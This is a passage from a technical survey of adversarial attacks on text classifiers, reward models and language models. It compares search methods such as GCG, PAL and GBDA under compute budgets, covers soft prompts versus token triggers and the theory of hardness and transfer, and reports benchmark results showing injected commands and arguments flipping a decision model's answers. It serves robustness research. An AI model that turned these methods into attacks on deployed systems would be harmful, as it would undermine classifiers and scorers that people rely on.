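A FLOP count can miss work that someone did earlier. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, count the FLOPs of every model that an attack runs, including any that suggest or judge texts. They point out that an attacker who looks up ready-made prompts would still register zero FLOPs. Copying a published universal trigger would also register zero.

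A comparison of the computation each search needs also has to count the same kind of success. If a classifier accepts only text, the computation for a soft prompt has to include converting it into tokens that still work, along with every attempt in which the conversion fails.

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, measured both time and success for attacks on three classifiers. The classifiers sorted news articles into real and fake, emails into spam and legitimate, and Yelp reviews into positive and negative. Each attack could replace up to 20% of a text's words with paraphrases from the same lists, but they searched in different ways:

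- The gradient-only search chose replacements by the first-order estimate, without testing them.
- The greedy search tested replacements on the classifier and changed one word at a time.
- The combined search, which Lei and colleagues designed, used the size of the gradient to pick five words and then tested combinations of replacements for them.

The table gives each search's success rate, followed by its approximate time per success relative to the combined search.

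| Classifier | Gradient only | Greedy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 12.8% (2) | 28.4% (8) | 45.4% (1) |
| Spam | 3.4% (7) | 24.9% (7) | 45.3% (1) |
| Yelp reviews | 9.1% (4) | 45.0% (5) | 55.9% (1) |

The gradient-only search took the least time per text in all three tasks, but it failed so often that each success took two to seven times as long as with the combined search. The greedy search may look worse here than it should, because the classifiers ran with dropout, which switched off a random 5% of their internal units during the attack. Lei and colleagues note that this noise can hide the small gain from changing one word. Changing five words at once makes the gain easier to detect.

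The time a search takes also depends on the software and the type of search, not just the number of FLOPs. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran GCG with identical settings in their own software and in a popular existing program. The runs ended with similar losses, but took about 60 minutes on average in one program and 149 in the other. A graphics processor can test many GCG candidates at once, whereas each soft prompt step can't start until the previous one finishes.

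### Which search gets furthest on the same budget?

Researchers can compare searches fairly by giving each the same number of FLOPs. The two largest comparisons of this kind tested attacks on language models that generate text, not classifiers, so their rankings are indirect evidence about sentiment or spam classifiers. They also covered only searches that end in real tokens, which excludes soft prompts.

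In the first comparison, Ben-Tov and Sharif ran 14 search methods on four language models, limiting each run to $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs, roughly what one standard GCG run uses on those models. They ranked the methods by the lowest loss each reached in a run and averaged the ranks over 45 runs per model.

PAL and MAC, two variants of GCG, had the best average ranks, at about 3 and 3.5, followed by GCG at about 4.5. GBDA and PEZ, the only continuous relaxations in the comparison, ranked well below these three but above HotFlip. Differences of less than about 1.5 ranks could be due to chance, so PAL's lead over GCG is statistically significant but MAC's isn't.

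PAL tested 128 candidates per step, MAC 256 and GCG 512. By the cost model, PAL could take about four times as many steps as GCG with the same computation, and MAC about twice as many. This may explain part of their lead over GCG. But MAC also carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps, and PAL changes how the search draws candidates, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each change contributes.

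A version of PAL that used random numbers in place of the gradient roughly matched GCG, with an average rank of about 5. This doesn't show that the gradient is useless, because the random version tested only 32 candidates per step. It used about 6% as much computation per step as GCG, so it could take about 16 times as many steps. A better comparison is with PAL itself, which used the real gradient and ranked about two places higher, though PAL also tested four times as many candidates per step as the random version.

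The ranking changed little when Ben-Tov and Sharif cut the budget to a third or a tenth. At a thirtieth, or $10^{16}$ FLOPs, it agreed only moderately with the full-budget ranking (a rank correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean an identical order). PAL still came first and HotFlip last, but methods that build a trigger with a beam search ranked higher than they did at larger budgets.

The smallest budget may be the most relevant one for classifiers. It would allow about 17 steps of GCG, or roughly 8,500 tested triggers, which is still more than the 1,280 per text that Howe and colleagues tested in their attacks on classifiers. The methods could therefore rank quite differently in a short attack on a sentiment classifier.

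Ben-Tov and Sharif also repeated the comparison on four embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, for example to help a search engine find related documents. These models are somewhat closer to classifiers because they don't generate text. The ranking was very similar to the earlier one (correlation 0.94), and PAL, MAC and GCG again took the first three places.

The second comparison, *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026), gives a different picture of continuous methods. It tested 33 published methods on five language models, with $10^{17}$ FLOPs per run. The task was to make the model produce ten randomly chosen tokens. Random targets have no meaning that a search could exploit, so the test measures how well each method optimises.

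GCG, projected gradient descent and ADC had nearly equal average losses of 4.43, 4.44 and 4.47, while GBDA and PEZ were near 11. Some continuous relaxations can therefore perform about as well as GCG on the same budget, at least on this task. The first comparison did not include projected gradient descent or ADC.

ADC and GCG nearly tied on average, but their results differed widely between models. ADC had a much lower loss than GCG on one small model and a clearly higher loss on two others. Tuning also changed their order. Panfilov and colleagues used a program to try 100 combinations of settings for each of 25 methods on a single model, then tested each method's most successful combination on all five models. GCG improved and moved well ahead of ADC. ADC improved on the model used for tuning but became worse on average, probably because its new settings suited that model too closely.

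The best results came from methods written by an AI agent, which had access to the published methods and could test its own versions. Its strongest method, a modified form of ADC, had a lower average loss than any published method, tuned or not, although tuned GCG did better on one of the five models. This is good evidence that relaxations aren't inherently wasteful.

The gradient also matters more in the random-target test, where all four gradient-free methods did far worse than GCG, although the random version of PAL wasn't tested. Useful swaps may be harder to find by chance when the model has to produce ten specific tokens. Random swaps may work better against a two-class classifier, which has only one wrong answer.

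Guo and colleagues designed GBDA to attack classifiers, and it can work well against them despite its low rank. On AG News it was stronger than BERT-Attack, but its 100 rounds of ten samples each took as much computation as 3,000 forward passes per text. That is about 14 times the classifier computation that BERT-Attack's queries needed, not counting the separate models that both attacks use to keep the text natural.

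### Predicting the gradient to skip the backward pass

By the cost model, two thirds of a soft prompt step goes on the backward pass. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, avoid that cost by estimating the gradient from numbers that the forward pass has already produced. Inside the network, each token has a vector $\mathbf{h}$, called its hidden state. The method predicts the gradient at that token's embedding with a linear formula:

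$$\hat{\mathbf{g}} = A\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}.$$

To find $A$ and $\mathbf{b}$, the attacker runs ordinary forward and backward passes on a set of sample texts, records the hidden states and gradients, and then fits the formula to these pairs by linear regression. During the attack, the attacker can stop the forward pass at an intermediate layer and multiply the hidden states there by $A$.

There is a theoretical reason to expect a linear formula to work. If $\mathbf{h}$ and $\mathbf{g}$ follow a joint Gaussian distribution, the best possible prediction of $\mathbf{g}$ from $\mathbf{h}$ is exactly linear, with

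$$A = \Sigma_{gh}\Sigma_{hh}^{-1},$$

where $\Sigma_{gh}$ holds the covariances between the gradient and the hidden state, and $\Sigma_{hh}$ those within the hidden state. Ciosek and colleagues show that this applies to an idealised, infinitely wide network. In a real network, the same formula still gives the best linear prediction, but a nonlinear one could be better.

In tests on language models that generate text, using the predicted gradient lowered the success rate of a one-step attack on one model's embeddings from 12.6% to 6.8%. But each attempt was so much faster that the number of successes per second rose from 0.65 to 4.11. The loss of accuracy was more serious in attacks with many steps, probably because errors accumulate. On another model, using the predicted gradient lowered the success rate of a ten-step attack from 72.1% to 18.7%.

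Predicted gradients did less harm to GCG, which tests its candidates. Its success rates stayed similar, and it produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successes per second in every case where it succeeded at all.

This speed-up is larger than we would expect from the FLOP count. In a GCG step with 512 candidates, the backward pass accounts for only 0.4% of the FLOPs, so removing it should make almost no difference. Even if predicting the gradient took no computation, each step could be 1.5 times as fast only if the search tested six or fewer candidates per step. A larger speed-up must come from something not included in the FLOP count, such as a backward pass that runs much more slowly than its FLOPs imply.

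The attacker also has to train the predictor. In one experiment, this took between 159 and 260 seconds, and the method saved time overall only after about 1,280 to 2,113 attacked texts. Each predictor works for one model, one objective and one kind of text. The method therefore suits someone who wants to attack the same fixed classifier on thousands of film reviews, but for a few dozen, training would take more time than it saves.

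### Can any search be sure of finding the best prompt?

None of these searches guarantees the best possible result. Lei and colleagues studied a task in which the attacker may replace up to $m$ words, each from its own list of alternatives, to get the highest possible score for the wrong label. They proved that finding the best replacements is NP-hard in general, so a method that always found them quickly could also quickly solve a large family of difficult problems.

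The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. Suppose that replacing the first word of a text adds 3 to an internal quantity $s$ that starts at 0, and replacing the second, third and fourth adds 5, 10 and 14. The score for the wrong label is $-(s - 17)^2$, which reaches its maximum of 0 only when $s$ is 17. To find the best attack, the attacker has to find that 3 and 14 add up to 17. This is easy with four words, but the number of combinations doubles with every extra word.

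The result is about the worst case and doesn't show that any particular sentiment classifier is hard to attack. It also matters little for one-word triggers, since testing every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary on one review would take only $10^{16}$ FLOPs with the billion-parameter classifier.

The problem becomes easy if the attacker trusts the first-order estimate, because the estimated effects of different replacements add up. The best choice is then the $m$ words with the largest estimates. The gradient-only search works this way, and its low success rates show how much the approximation can weaken an attack.

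Lei and colleagues also found a condition under which a greedy search is provably good. Let $f(S)$ be the largest increase in the wrong label's score that the attacker can get by changing only words in the set $S$. The function $f$ is submodular if changing one more word never helps more when the attacker has already changed others. Formally, for any sets $X \subseteq Y$ and any word $i$ outside $Y$,

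$$f(X \cup \{i\}) - f(X) \;\ge\; f(Y \cup \{i\}) - f(Y).$$

Replacing words can have diminishing returns. For example, replacing "superb" might raise the score for "negative" by 3 on its own, but only by 1 if the attacker has already replaced "delightful".

The greedy search starts with no changes and repeatedly adds the word that increases $f$ the most. Suppose the best set of $m$ words gives an increase of $F^*$. If the search has reached $f(S)$ so far, adding all the words in the best set would close the remaining gap of $F^* - f(S)$. Because of diminishing returns, their separate gains must add up to at least that gap, so at least one of them closes a share of $1/m$ or more. Each step therefore leaves at most $1 - 1/m$ of the gap, and after $m$ steps

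$$f(S) \;\ge\; \Big(1 - \big(1 - \tfrac{1}{m}\big)^m\Big) F^* \;\ge\; \Big(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\Big) F^* \approx 0.63\,F^*.$$

With three words, the greedy search achieves at least 70% of the best possible increase. That may not be enough for a successful attack. If the best increase is 5 and changing the classifier's answer takes an increase of 4, the greedy search might reach only 3.5. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker can compute $f$ exactly, which may require reconsidering earlier replacements each time a word is added to the set. Practical greedy searches usually keep earlier replacements.

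Lei and colleagues proved that $f$ is submodular for two kinds of classifier, but only under narrow conditions. The first is a simplified convolutional network, which applies a set of filters to short groups of words and keeps each filter's strongest response. The groups must not overlap, the final weights must not be negative, and no permitted replacement may lower any filter's response. The second is a recurrent network with a single hidden unit, positive weights and an activation function that rises more and more slowly. The recurrent classifier in their experiments had 512 hidden units, and neither proof covers BERT.

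A larger model could easily break the condition. If two words have no effect separately but raise the score together, as could happen with a phrase that has its own meaning, the second word adds more once the first is present, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. The guarantee doesn't apply to most of the classifiers that people attack, so it is better treated as a possible explanation for why greedy attacks often work well.

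### When the rules leave little to search

Sometimes the choice of search hardly matters because the rules of the attack permit so few changes. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) found this in *Don't Search for a Search Method* while testing a method that estimates gradients from a classifier's outputs. They attacked two BERT classifiers, one for film reviews and one for natural language inference, by replacing words.

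Under their strict rules, a replacement had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word, be the same part of speech and keep the whole text very similar to the original. In the embedding space they used, the average token had only 0.72 neighbours that met the cosine requirement, even before the other rules were applied. Many tokens had none, and those with any had 2.63 on average, few enough for an attacker to try them all.

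The results for film reviews show that a sophisticated search could add little. The table includes particle swarm optimisation, which improves a population of altered texts at once, and random sampling, which tries permitted words at random and keeps those that help.

| Search | Success, strict rules | Average queries | Success, no rules | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | 22.0% | 2,456 | 100% | 4,010 |
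| Greedy | 20.6% | 35 | 100% | 1,112 |
| Random sampling | 17.3% | 15 | 98.7% | 16 |

With strict rules, the particle swarm used 70 times as many queries as the greedy search, but its success rate on the reviews was only 1.4 percentage points higher. Even a method that always picked the permitted word furthest from the original, without comparing the alternatives on the classifier, succeeded on 12.3% of reviews with about five queries.

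Without the rules, almost any search worked, even though each word had up to 50 possible replacements. Berger and colleagues conclude that the usual tests are too strict with the rules and too easy without them to show which search is better. However, success rates don't measure how much of a review each search changes. In the test without rules, random sampling changed 37.5% of the words in a review on average, while the greedy search changed only 9.2%. The greedy search's extra thousand or so queries mostly made the edit smaller, and a smaller edit is more likely to preserve the review's meaning.

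## Which kind of attack is stronger?

If an attacker can insert any vectors, the best soft prompt of a given length is at least as strong as the best trigger of that length, because a soft prompt can copy the embeddings of the trigger's tokens. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) make this point in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* and add that a trigger can't always copy a soft prompt, because a soft prompt's vectors need not match any tokens.

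This containment argument also applies to universal attacks, provided that both prompts have the same length and position and the attacker judges them on the same texts. Length matters because one free vector may well be weaker than 100 tokens. The argument doesn't apply to texts that weren't used in the search. A soft prompt has many more numbers to adjust, so it could overfit the tuning texts and do worse than a trigger on new ones. The strength of the best soft prompt is also irrelevant to a spammer whose target accepts only text.

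### What can a vector do that a token can't?

The containment argument doesn't settle whether the best soft prompt is much stronger than the best trigger or only equally strong. Petrov and colleagues studied this in LLaMA-7B, a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They got 24,426 different completions when they used each token in turn as the whole prompt. By varying one free vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token completions without trying to find them all. Single tokens could produce at most 32,000, since each token gives only one completion.

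Petrov and colleagues also proved that one vector can hold an entire sequence. In their construction, each coordinate of the vector represents one token. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, the vector $(0.2, 0.6, 0)$ stands for tokens 3, 7 and 1, and the network decodes one coordinate at a time. They chose the network's weights by hand, so the proof shows what a transformer (the type of network behind BERT and GPT-2) could do, but a trained one may behave differently. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) provides evidence from trained models. In one experiment, 16 tuned vectors held 7,168 tokens of text for the small language model Llama-3.2-1B, or 448 per vector.

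A two-class classifier has far fewer possible outputs, so the extra capacity may matter less. A version of Petrov and colleagues' counting argument still applies. Sixteen reviews can receive $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ patterns of labels, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens offers only 50,000 one-token triggers, so these triggers can't produce every pattern. In general, triggers of $L$ tokens can't produce every pattern on more than about $15.6L$ texts.

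But a universal attack on positive reviews needs only one pattern of outputs, the one in which every review is classified as negative, and a single token might produce it. The word "nobody" came close to doing this in Wallace and colleagues' natural language inference experiments. A soft prompt could have a larger advantage when the same prompt has to make positive reviews be classified as negative and negative reviews as positive, because that pattern is more complicated.

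Petrov and colleagues also found a limit that applies to both soft prompts and triggers. In an attention layer, each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that add up to 1. Suppose that, without a prompt, one position puts a weight of 0.6 on "delightful" and 0.4 on "film". If a prompt then takes 90% of the weight, "delightful" keeps 0.06 and "film" 0.04, the same ratio as before. The prompt can outweigh the review and push the layer's output in a fixed direction, but it can't make that layer put more weight on "film" than on "delightful". Later layers receive altered vectors, so the limit is looser for the network as a whole. Outweighing the review is often enough for an attacker who wants the same label every time.

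Long triggers may be especially good for universal attacks. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a prompt made of tokens is much longer than the text after it, a language model gives nearly the same output for any two texts of equal length that end in the same token. The difference between the outputs shrinks roughly in proportion to the length of the text divided by the length of the prompt. This is close to the goal of a universal attack, although the shared answer also has to be wrong. The theorem concerns answers longer than the text, so it applies to classifiers only by analogy.

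Yu and colleagues also proved that token prompts have limits even when they can be fairly long. For some sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can be made to give every possible set of answers by changing the token prompt. Earlier work had shown that soft prompts can make a transformer memorise any finite dataset, though Yu and colleagues caution that this result rests on a quite different setting from theirs. Their limit also depends on answers having unlimited length. They show that when answers have a maximum length, as class labels do, someone who knows the questions in advance can design a transformer that token prompts control completely. So the theory doesn't rule out a trigger that works as well as any soft prompt against a particular classifier.

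### The best prompt and the best one a search finds

The containment argument compares the best possible discrete and continuous prompts, but an attacker may find neither. Yu and colleagues proved that finding the best token prompt is NP-hard, even for a single input with a single desired answer. Their proof encodes a logic puzzle in a specially built transformer, so that finding a good enough prompt would solve the puzzle. Like Lei and colleagues' result on replacing words, this result describes the worst case, and finding the best prompt may be much easier for ordinary sentiment classifiers.

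Tuning a soft prompt isn't guaranteed to work either, because gradient descent can settle on a poor solution, but it tends to be the easier search. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found that leading token searches of the time often failed on language models even where brute force had shown that a working input existed, while attacks through continuous image inputs succeeded easily. Schwinn and colleagues report that their embedding attacks on open chat models succeeded orders of magnitude faster than earlier attacks. On one model, however, the success rate of a universal soft prompt fell from 87.1% to 71.2% as they added vectors.

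When a soft prompt beats a trigger in an experiment, the reason could be that no good trigger exists or that the search missed it. For a one-token trigger, a researcher can tell which by testing all 50,000 tokens on a batch of reviews. This finds the best trigger for certain, so any remaining gap must come from the restriction to real tokens. Ten-token triggers have too many combinations to test, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

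### When a limit on the vectors excludes real tokens

The containment argument fails if the attacker may move the embeddings only a short distance. An attack with a limit of $\epsilon$ includes the swap from token $i$ to token $j$ only if

$$\lVert \mathbf{e}(j) - \mathbf{e}(i) \rVert_2 \le \epsilon.$$

In Miyato and colleagues' film-review classifier, even a single swap between similar words would exceed the distance limit used in training, which was 5 for a whole review. With 256 rescaled numbers per embedding, two unrelated embeddings would be about $\sqrt{2 \times 256} \approx 23$ apart. Two words with a cosine similarity of 0.8, HotFlip's threshold for acceptable replacements, would still be about 10 apart, twice the limit.

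*SemRoDe* (2024), which trains classifiers to resist word substitutions, also describes a substitution as a large shift in embedding space that varies by word pair, and calls the usual limit of 0.5 on embedding perturbations in training small by comparison. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) found that classifiers trained on embedding perturbations resisted word substitutions best when the limit was so loose that it had no effect.

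A limited perturbation can also change every word in a review slightly at once, which word swaps can't do. Neither attack can make every change the other can, so only experiments can show which is stronger against a given classifier.

### One scorer attacked with a vector and with tokens

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) applies both kinds of attack to a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a piece of reasoning. Developers use these scores to train language models and to choose between solutions. Like a classifier, a process reward model rates a text with a number, here between 0 and 1.

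The researchers took flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and looked for an addition that would raise the solutions' average score. The scorers were two versions of Skywork, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen. Skywork estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, and its score after the last step is used for the whole solution. Qwen is meant to detect the first wrong step, so the solution's score is its lowest step score.

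The continuous attack tuned a single free vector and placed it after each solution. It was tested only on the smaller Skywork scorer, where it raised the average score substantially. The result is shown in a plot, and the score it reached is not stated.

For the discrete attack, they searched over mixtures of tokens with the Gumbel-softmax, as GBDA does. To push each mixture towards a single token, they added a penalty on its entropy,

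$$\Omega = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{v=1}^{V} \pi_{iv} \log \pi_{iv},$$

where $k$ is the number of added tokens. The penalty is zero when every position holds one token. It is largest for an even mixture, at about 10.8 per position for a vocabulary of 50,000. Its weight rose from 0.0001 to 0.1 over 1,000 steps, so the search could mix tokens freely at first and had to choose between them later. The table gives the best average score on eight flawed solutions.

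| Tokens added | Skywork, 1.5 billion | Skywork, 7 billion | Qwen, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.237 | 0.287 | 0.658 |
| 1 | 0.289 | 0.222 | 0.355 |
| 50 | 0.576 | 0.352 | 0.354 |
| 100 | 0.954 | 0.346 | 0.437 |

On the smaller Skywork scorer, one token raised the score by only 0.052, whereas one free vector raised it substantially. Much of the attack's strength was lost in going from a vector to a token, but we can't say how much without a score for the vector. Some of the loss may also have occurred because the search missed the best token. With only one position to fill, Tiwari and colleagues could have tested every token in the vocabulary and found the best one for certain.

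The 100-token trigger scored 0.954. By the containment argument, the best 100-vector soft prompt must score at least as high on the same solutions, and no score can exceed 1, so its lead is at most 0.046. The trigger's score also rose during the search as the mixtures narrowed to single tokens, whereas Zhang and colleagues' attack collapsed when they projected a finished vector onto the nearest token. The 100 tokens worked on new problems too, raising the average score of eight solutions from the 2025 competition from 0.305 to 0.924. A long trigger can therefore be nearly as strong as any soft prompt of the same length, at least against a weak scorer.

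The other two scorers resisted the attack much better. The larger Skywork model's score never rose above 0.352, and every addition lowered Qwen's score. A search can end below the starting score because it must fill all $k$ positions, even when the best available token lowers the score.

Tiwari and colleagues attribute Qwen's resistance to its use of the lowest step score, because raising one step's score can lower another's. Alternatively, the search may have been too weak. GBDA, which relies on the same relaxation, ranked well below GCG when Ben-Tov and Sharif gave both the same amount of computation. Tiwari and colleagues didn't try a soft-prompt attack on Qwen, which would have helped distinguish these explanations. The failure of 100 free vectors would be much better evidence of resistance than the failure of 100 tokens.

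### Token attacks on small and large classifiers

Howe and colleagues ran many more experiments on ordinary classifiers, using only token attacks. They trained classifiers from Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and from Qwen2.5, a later family, with 0.5 to 14 billion. Besides spam and film reviews, the tasks were to pick the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, pick the more harmless of two, check whether two passwords match, and decide which of two words is longer. They ran the last two only on Pythia.

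Before the attack, the classifiers were more accurate on some tasks than others. The smallest Pythia model classified at least 98% of emails and 86% of film reviews correctly. On helpfulness, the smallest and largest Pythia models were both only about 61% accurate, compared with roughly 50% for guessing. A classifier that is barely better than guessing probably gets many of its correct answers by a narrow margin, which would make them easy to flip.

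Larger models were sometimes much harder to attack. On IMDB reviews, for example, GCG's success rate fell from almost 100% to under 20% as model size increased. But on spam, GCG succeeded more often against a classifier with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and on word lengths, larger models were no harder to attack. Larger Qwen2.5 classifiers were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam, and not clearly on helpfulness.

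Howe and colleagues saw similarly uneven results with their other attacks, random tokens and BEAST, so the pattern isn't limited to GCG. Model size made less difference in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. They attribute this partly to Qwen2.5's narrower range of sizes and suspect that its enormous training set also contributed. Their success rates don't show which task is easiest to attack, because they ran longer attacks on some tasks than on others to keep the rates away from 0% and 100%.

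The amount of computation spent on the attack had a far more regular effect. Success rose smoothly with it across models, sizes and attacks. Howe and colleagues measure this computation as a fraction of what it took to pretrain the model, meaning the general training before it became a classifier. This sounds like a measure that depends heavily on size, but for Pythia it is nearly the same as counting rounds of the attack. All the Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, at a cost of roughly $6N$ FLOPs per token for a model with $N$ parameters, while a forward pass costs $2N$ per token. One millionth of the pretraining computation therefore pays for

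$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 6N \times 3 \times 10^{11}}{2N} = 900{,}000$$

tokens in forward passes, whatever the value of $N$. For an email of 300 tokens, that is 3,000 runs of the classifier, or about 23 rounds of GCG with 128 candidates each. An attack of this strength succeeded about half the time against Pythia spam classifiers that had no special training against attacks.

Qwen2.5 trained on 18 trillion tokens, so one millionth of its pretraining compute is enough for about 60 times as many rounds. Equal fractions are therefore not comparable between the two families.

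GCG needed more rounds to reach a given success rate against larger Pythia classifiers, but a similar number against Qwen2.5 classifiers of different sizes. Attacking the larger model always took more FLOPs, because each round requires more computation. A round against the largest Pythia classifier takes about 1,500 times as much computation as one against the smallest. Larger classifiers can therefore be harder to attack with a fixed amount of computation, even on a task where the attack doesn't need more rounds to succeed against them.

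Given the smooth rise, the success rate of under 20% on IMDB would probably be higher if the search ran for more than ten rounds. The rate is therefore a lower bound on what ten tokens can do to the largest classifier. By the containment argument, it is also a lower bound for the best ten-vector soft prompts, but Howe and colleagues didn't tune any, so their results don't show how much stronger those would be.

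### Edits and arguments against current models

Developers now also use typed decision models, language models that return a decision instead of text. Given an email or support request and a question about it, such a model returns a probability, one of several options or a level on a scale. The best known is Jev, from TypeSafe. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested Jev on 862 questions with twelve black-box attacks, which used Jev's answers and probabilities but no gradients.

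They were unusually careful about what counted as a success. They attacked only questions that Jev answered correctly, and used language models to remove any altered text that might have changed the right answer, which left 5,586 of 7,802 altered texts. Jev doesn't always give the same answer to the same request, so they also repeated the unaltered requests, and 0.17% of those answers were wrong. The attacks flipped 46.3% of correct decisions overall, but the rate varied widely by type of attack.

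| Change to the request | Correct decisions flipped |
|---|---|
| New order of the answer options | 2.4% |
| Paraphrase of a sentence | 8.0% |
| Synonyms | 9.1% |
| Changed characters | 24.1% |
| Another person's opinion about the answer | 57.5% |
| Irrelevant background | 67.4% |
| Flawed argument for a wrong answer | 77.2% |
| Direct command to give a wrong answer | 92.0% |

In one of the questions, Jev has to classify a bank customer's message, "How many disposable virtual cards can I make per day?" The correct category is "limit". Jev kept this answer with full confidence after changes to characters, words and sentences. But when the researchers added an argument that the answer had to be the account balance, Jev switched to "balance" with a confidence of at least 0.96.

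The 9.1% for synonyms is far below TextFooler's results against BERT, but better models don't explain all of the difference. Hu and colleagues reviewed their edits and threw out those that might have changed the right answer, and TextFooler also did much worse under tighter rules. In *JevAdvBench*, adding wrong options that closely resembled the right one would have flipped 38.4% of decisions without the review, against 8.3% with it. Small edits were also weak against models other than Jev. When the researchers sent the same altered requests to eight open decision models, rewording flipped less than 13% of correct decisions on every one.

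Of the 862 reference answers, 586 are Jev's own stable answers from ten repeated runs, which could make Jev's accuracy before the attack look better than it is. This probably matters less for the success rates, because a panel of three language-model agents agreed with 98.8% of the labels that originally came from Jev.

The strongest attacks in the table add text to the request, as a trigger does, but they use readable sentences that a language model wrote and revised. On a sample of 465 combinations of question and attack, the first version flipped 13.1% of decisions, and trying more versions in the full search raised this to 43.2%. For the successful arguments and commands, the search took a median of 24 queries, compared with 578 for changed characters. Hu and colleagues didn't test gradient-based triggers or soft prompts, so we don't know whether ten strange tokens would fool Jev as often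 as a bad argument does.

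## Do adversarial prompts work on other inputs and other models?

An adversarial prompt can generalise to texts that the attacker didn't use in the search or transfer to models that the attacker didn't use, but a prompt that does one may not do the other. For example, a word swap tuned to a single film review may fool several classifiers but fail on every other review. A soft prompt may work on thousands of reviews but against only one classifier.

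### New inputs

Universal triggers usually keep working on new texts of the same kind, as Wallace and colleagues found with separate test reviews.

There is a statistical reason to expect this. An attacker who picks the best of $V^L$ triggers on $N$ texts may pick one that was partly lucky on those texts, but Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, limits how much luck can contribute. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, no trigger's success rate on new texts is lower than its rate on the search texts by more than

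$$\sqrt{\frac{L \ln V + \ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

With 1,000 texts, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 8 percentage points for a one-token trigger, 13 for three tokens and 24 for ten. The real loss is probably smaller, since the bound has to hold for every possible trigger.

The same calculation for a soft prompt of three vectors, each with 768 numbers of 16 bits, gives more than 350 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. Soft prompts can still generalise in practice. For example, Gao and Oates's single shift vector lowered accuracy on texts they hadn't used to tune it.

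The bound applies only when the new texts come from the same source as the old ones, so it doesn't cover a film-review trigger added to restaurant reviews. It also doesn't apply when the trigger is moved to a different position in the text. Wallace and colleagues moved triggers for question-answering models from the start of a paragraph to the end, and many still worked. One trigger's success rate rose from 31.6% to 37.4%.

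### Why text moves between models more easily than vectors

A trigger is text, so any language model can process it, though another model's tokenizer may split it into different tokens from the ones the attacker chose. A soft prompt consists of vectors, which fit only models with the same embedding size. For example, vectors tuned on a BERT model with 768 numbers per embedding don't fit RoBERTa-large, which uses 1,024.

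A soft prompt may not transfer even between models with equal embedding widths, because each model learns its own arrangement of the embedding space. Suppose a second classifier is identical to the one in the two-coordinate example, except that it stores the coordinates in the opposite order. Token $q$ is then at $(1,0)$ instead of $(0,1)$, but typing $q$ still gives a loss of −1.5. The best soft prompt for the first classifier, $(-0.1, 2)$, has a loss of −2.1 on that classifier but 44.2 on the second.

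Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove a more general version. Let a network compute $f(x) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation of the input, a vector of $H$ numbers. A second network uses the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^{\top}\mathbf{w}$, for some invertible matrix $Q$. The two matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any attack on the input transfers perfectly. If the attacker instead adds a vector $\mathbf{r}$ to the representation, the outputs change by

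$$\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{r} \quad \text{in the first network and} \quad \mathbf{w}^{\top}Q\mathbf{r} \quad \text{in the second.}$$

If $Q$ is a random rotation and $\mathbf{r}$ is the best attack of its length on the first network, its effect on the second network is equally likely to help or hurt the attacker. The average size of that effect is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of the effect on the first network, which is 2.9% for $H = 768$.

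Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation. Separately trained classifiers also don't compute exactly the same function, so text attacks won't transfer perfectly between them. The vector in the proof acts just before the output, whereas a soft prompt enters at the input and passes through many layers.

Their experiments on language models that generate text fit the theory fairly well. They tuned universal soft prompts of 80 vectors and tried them on other models of the same width. The prompts mostly failed on independently developed models, but consistently transferred among 13 versions of one model that differed only in their fine-tuning. The tuning results varied greatly with the random start, which makes the failures somewhat less conclusive.

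Two measures of similarity help explain the difference. The average cosine similarity between two models' representations of the same text was above 0.9 for the fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 for independent models. But some independent pairs scored as high as 0.99 on centred kernel alignment (CKA), which ignores rotations. These pairs may therefore arrange texts in much the same way but along different axes, as in the proof.

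Transfer between models could matter for classifiers because developers often fine-tune them from the same few public models. A soft prompt tuned on one BERT sentiment classifier might work on another, but Gupta and colleagues didn't test this.

### Triggers on models outside the search

In the natural language inference experiments, Wallace and colleagues used two models to search for triggers and left a third out of the search. All three were trained on the same dataset. The third had the same design as one of the first two but used ELMo, a language model that gives a word different vectors in different contexts.

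The held-out model was 90.88% accurate on test pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. Each of the five best trigger words, including "nobody" and "never", cut this to between 0.15% and 1.01%. On neutral pairs, where the first sentence neither supports nor rules out the second, the five best words lowered its accuracy by 64 percentage points on average, compared with 64 and 81 points for the two models used in the search. Contradictions were again much harder to flip, and the held-out model's accuracy on them fell by 19 points on average.

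This is very strong transfer, but the test conditions probably favoured it. The models were all trained on the same sentence pairs, so they may have learned the same misleading associations between words and labels.

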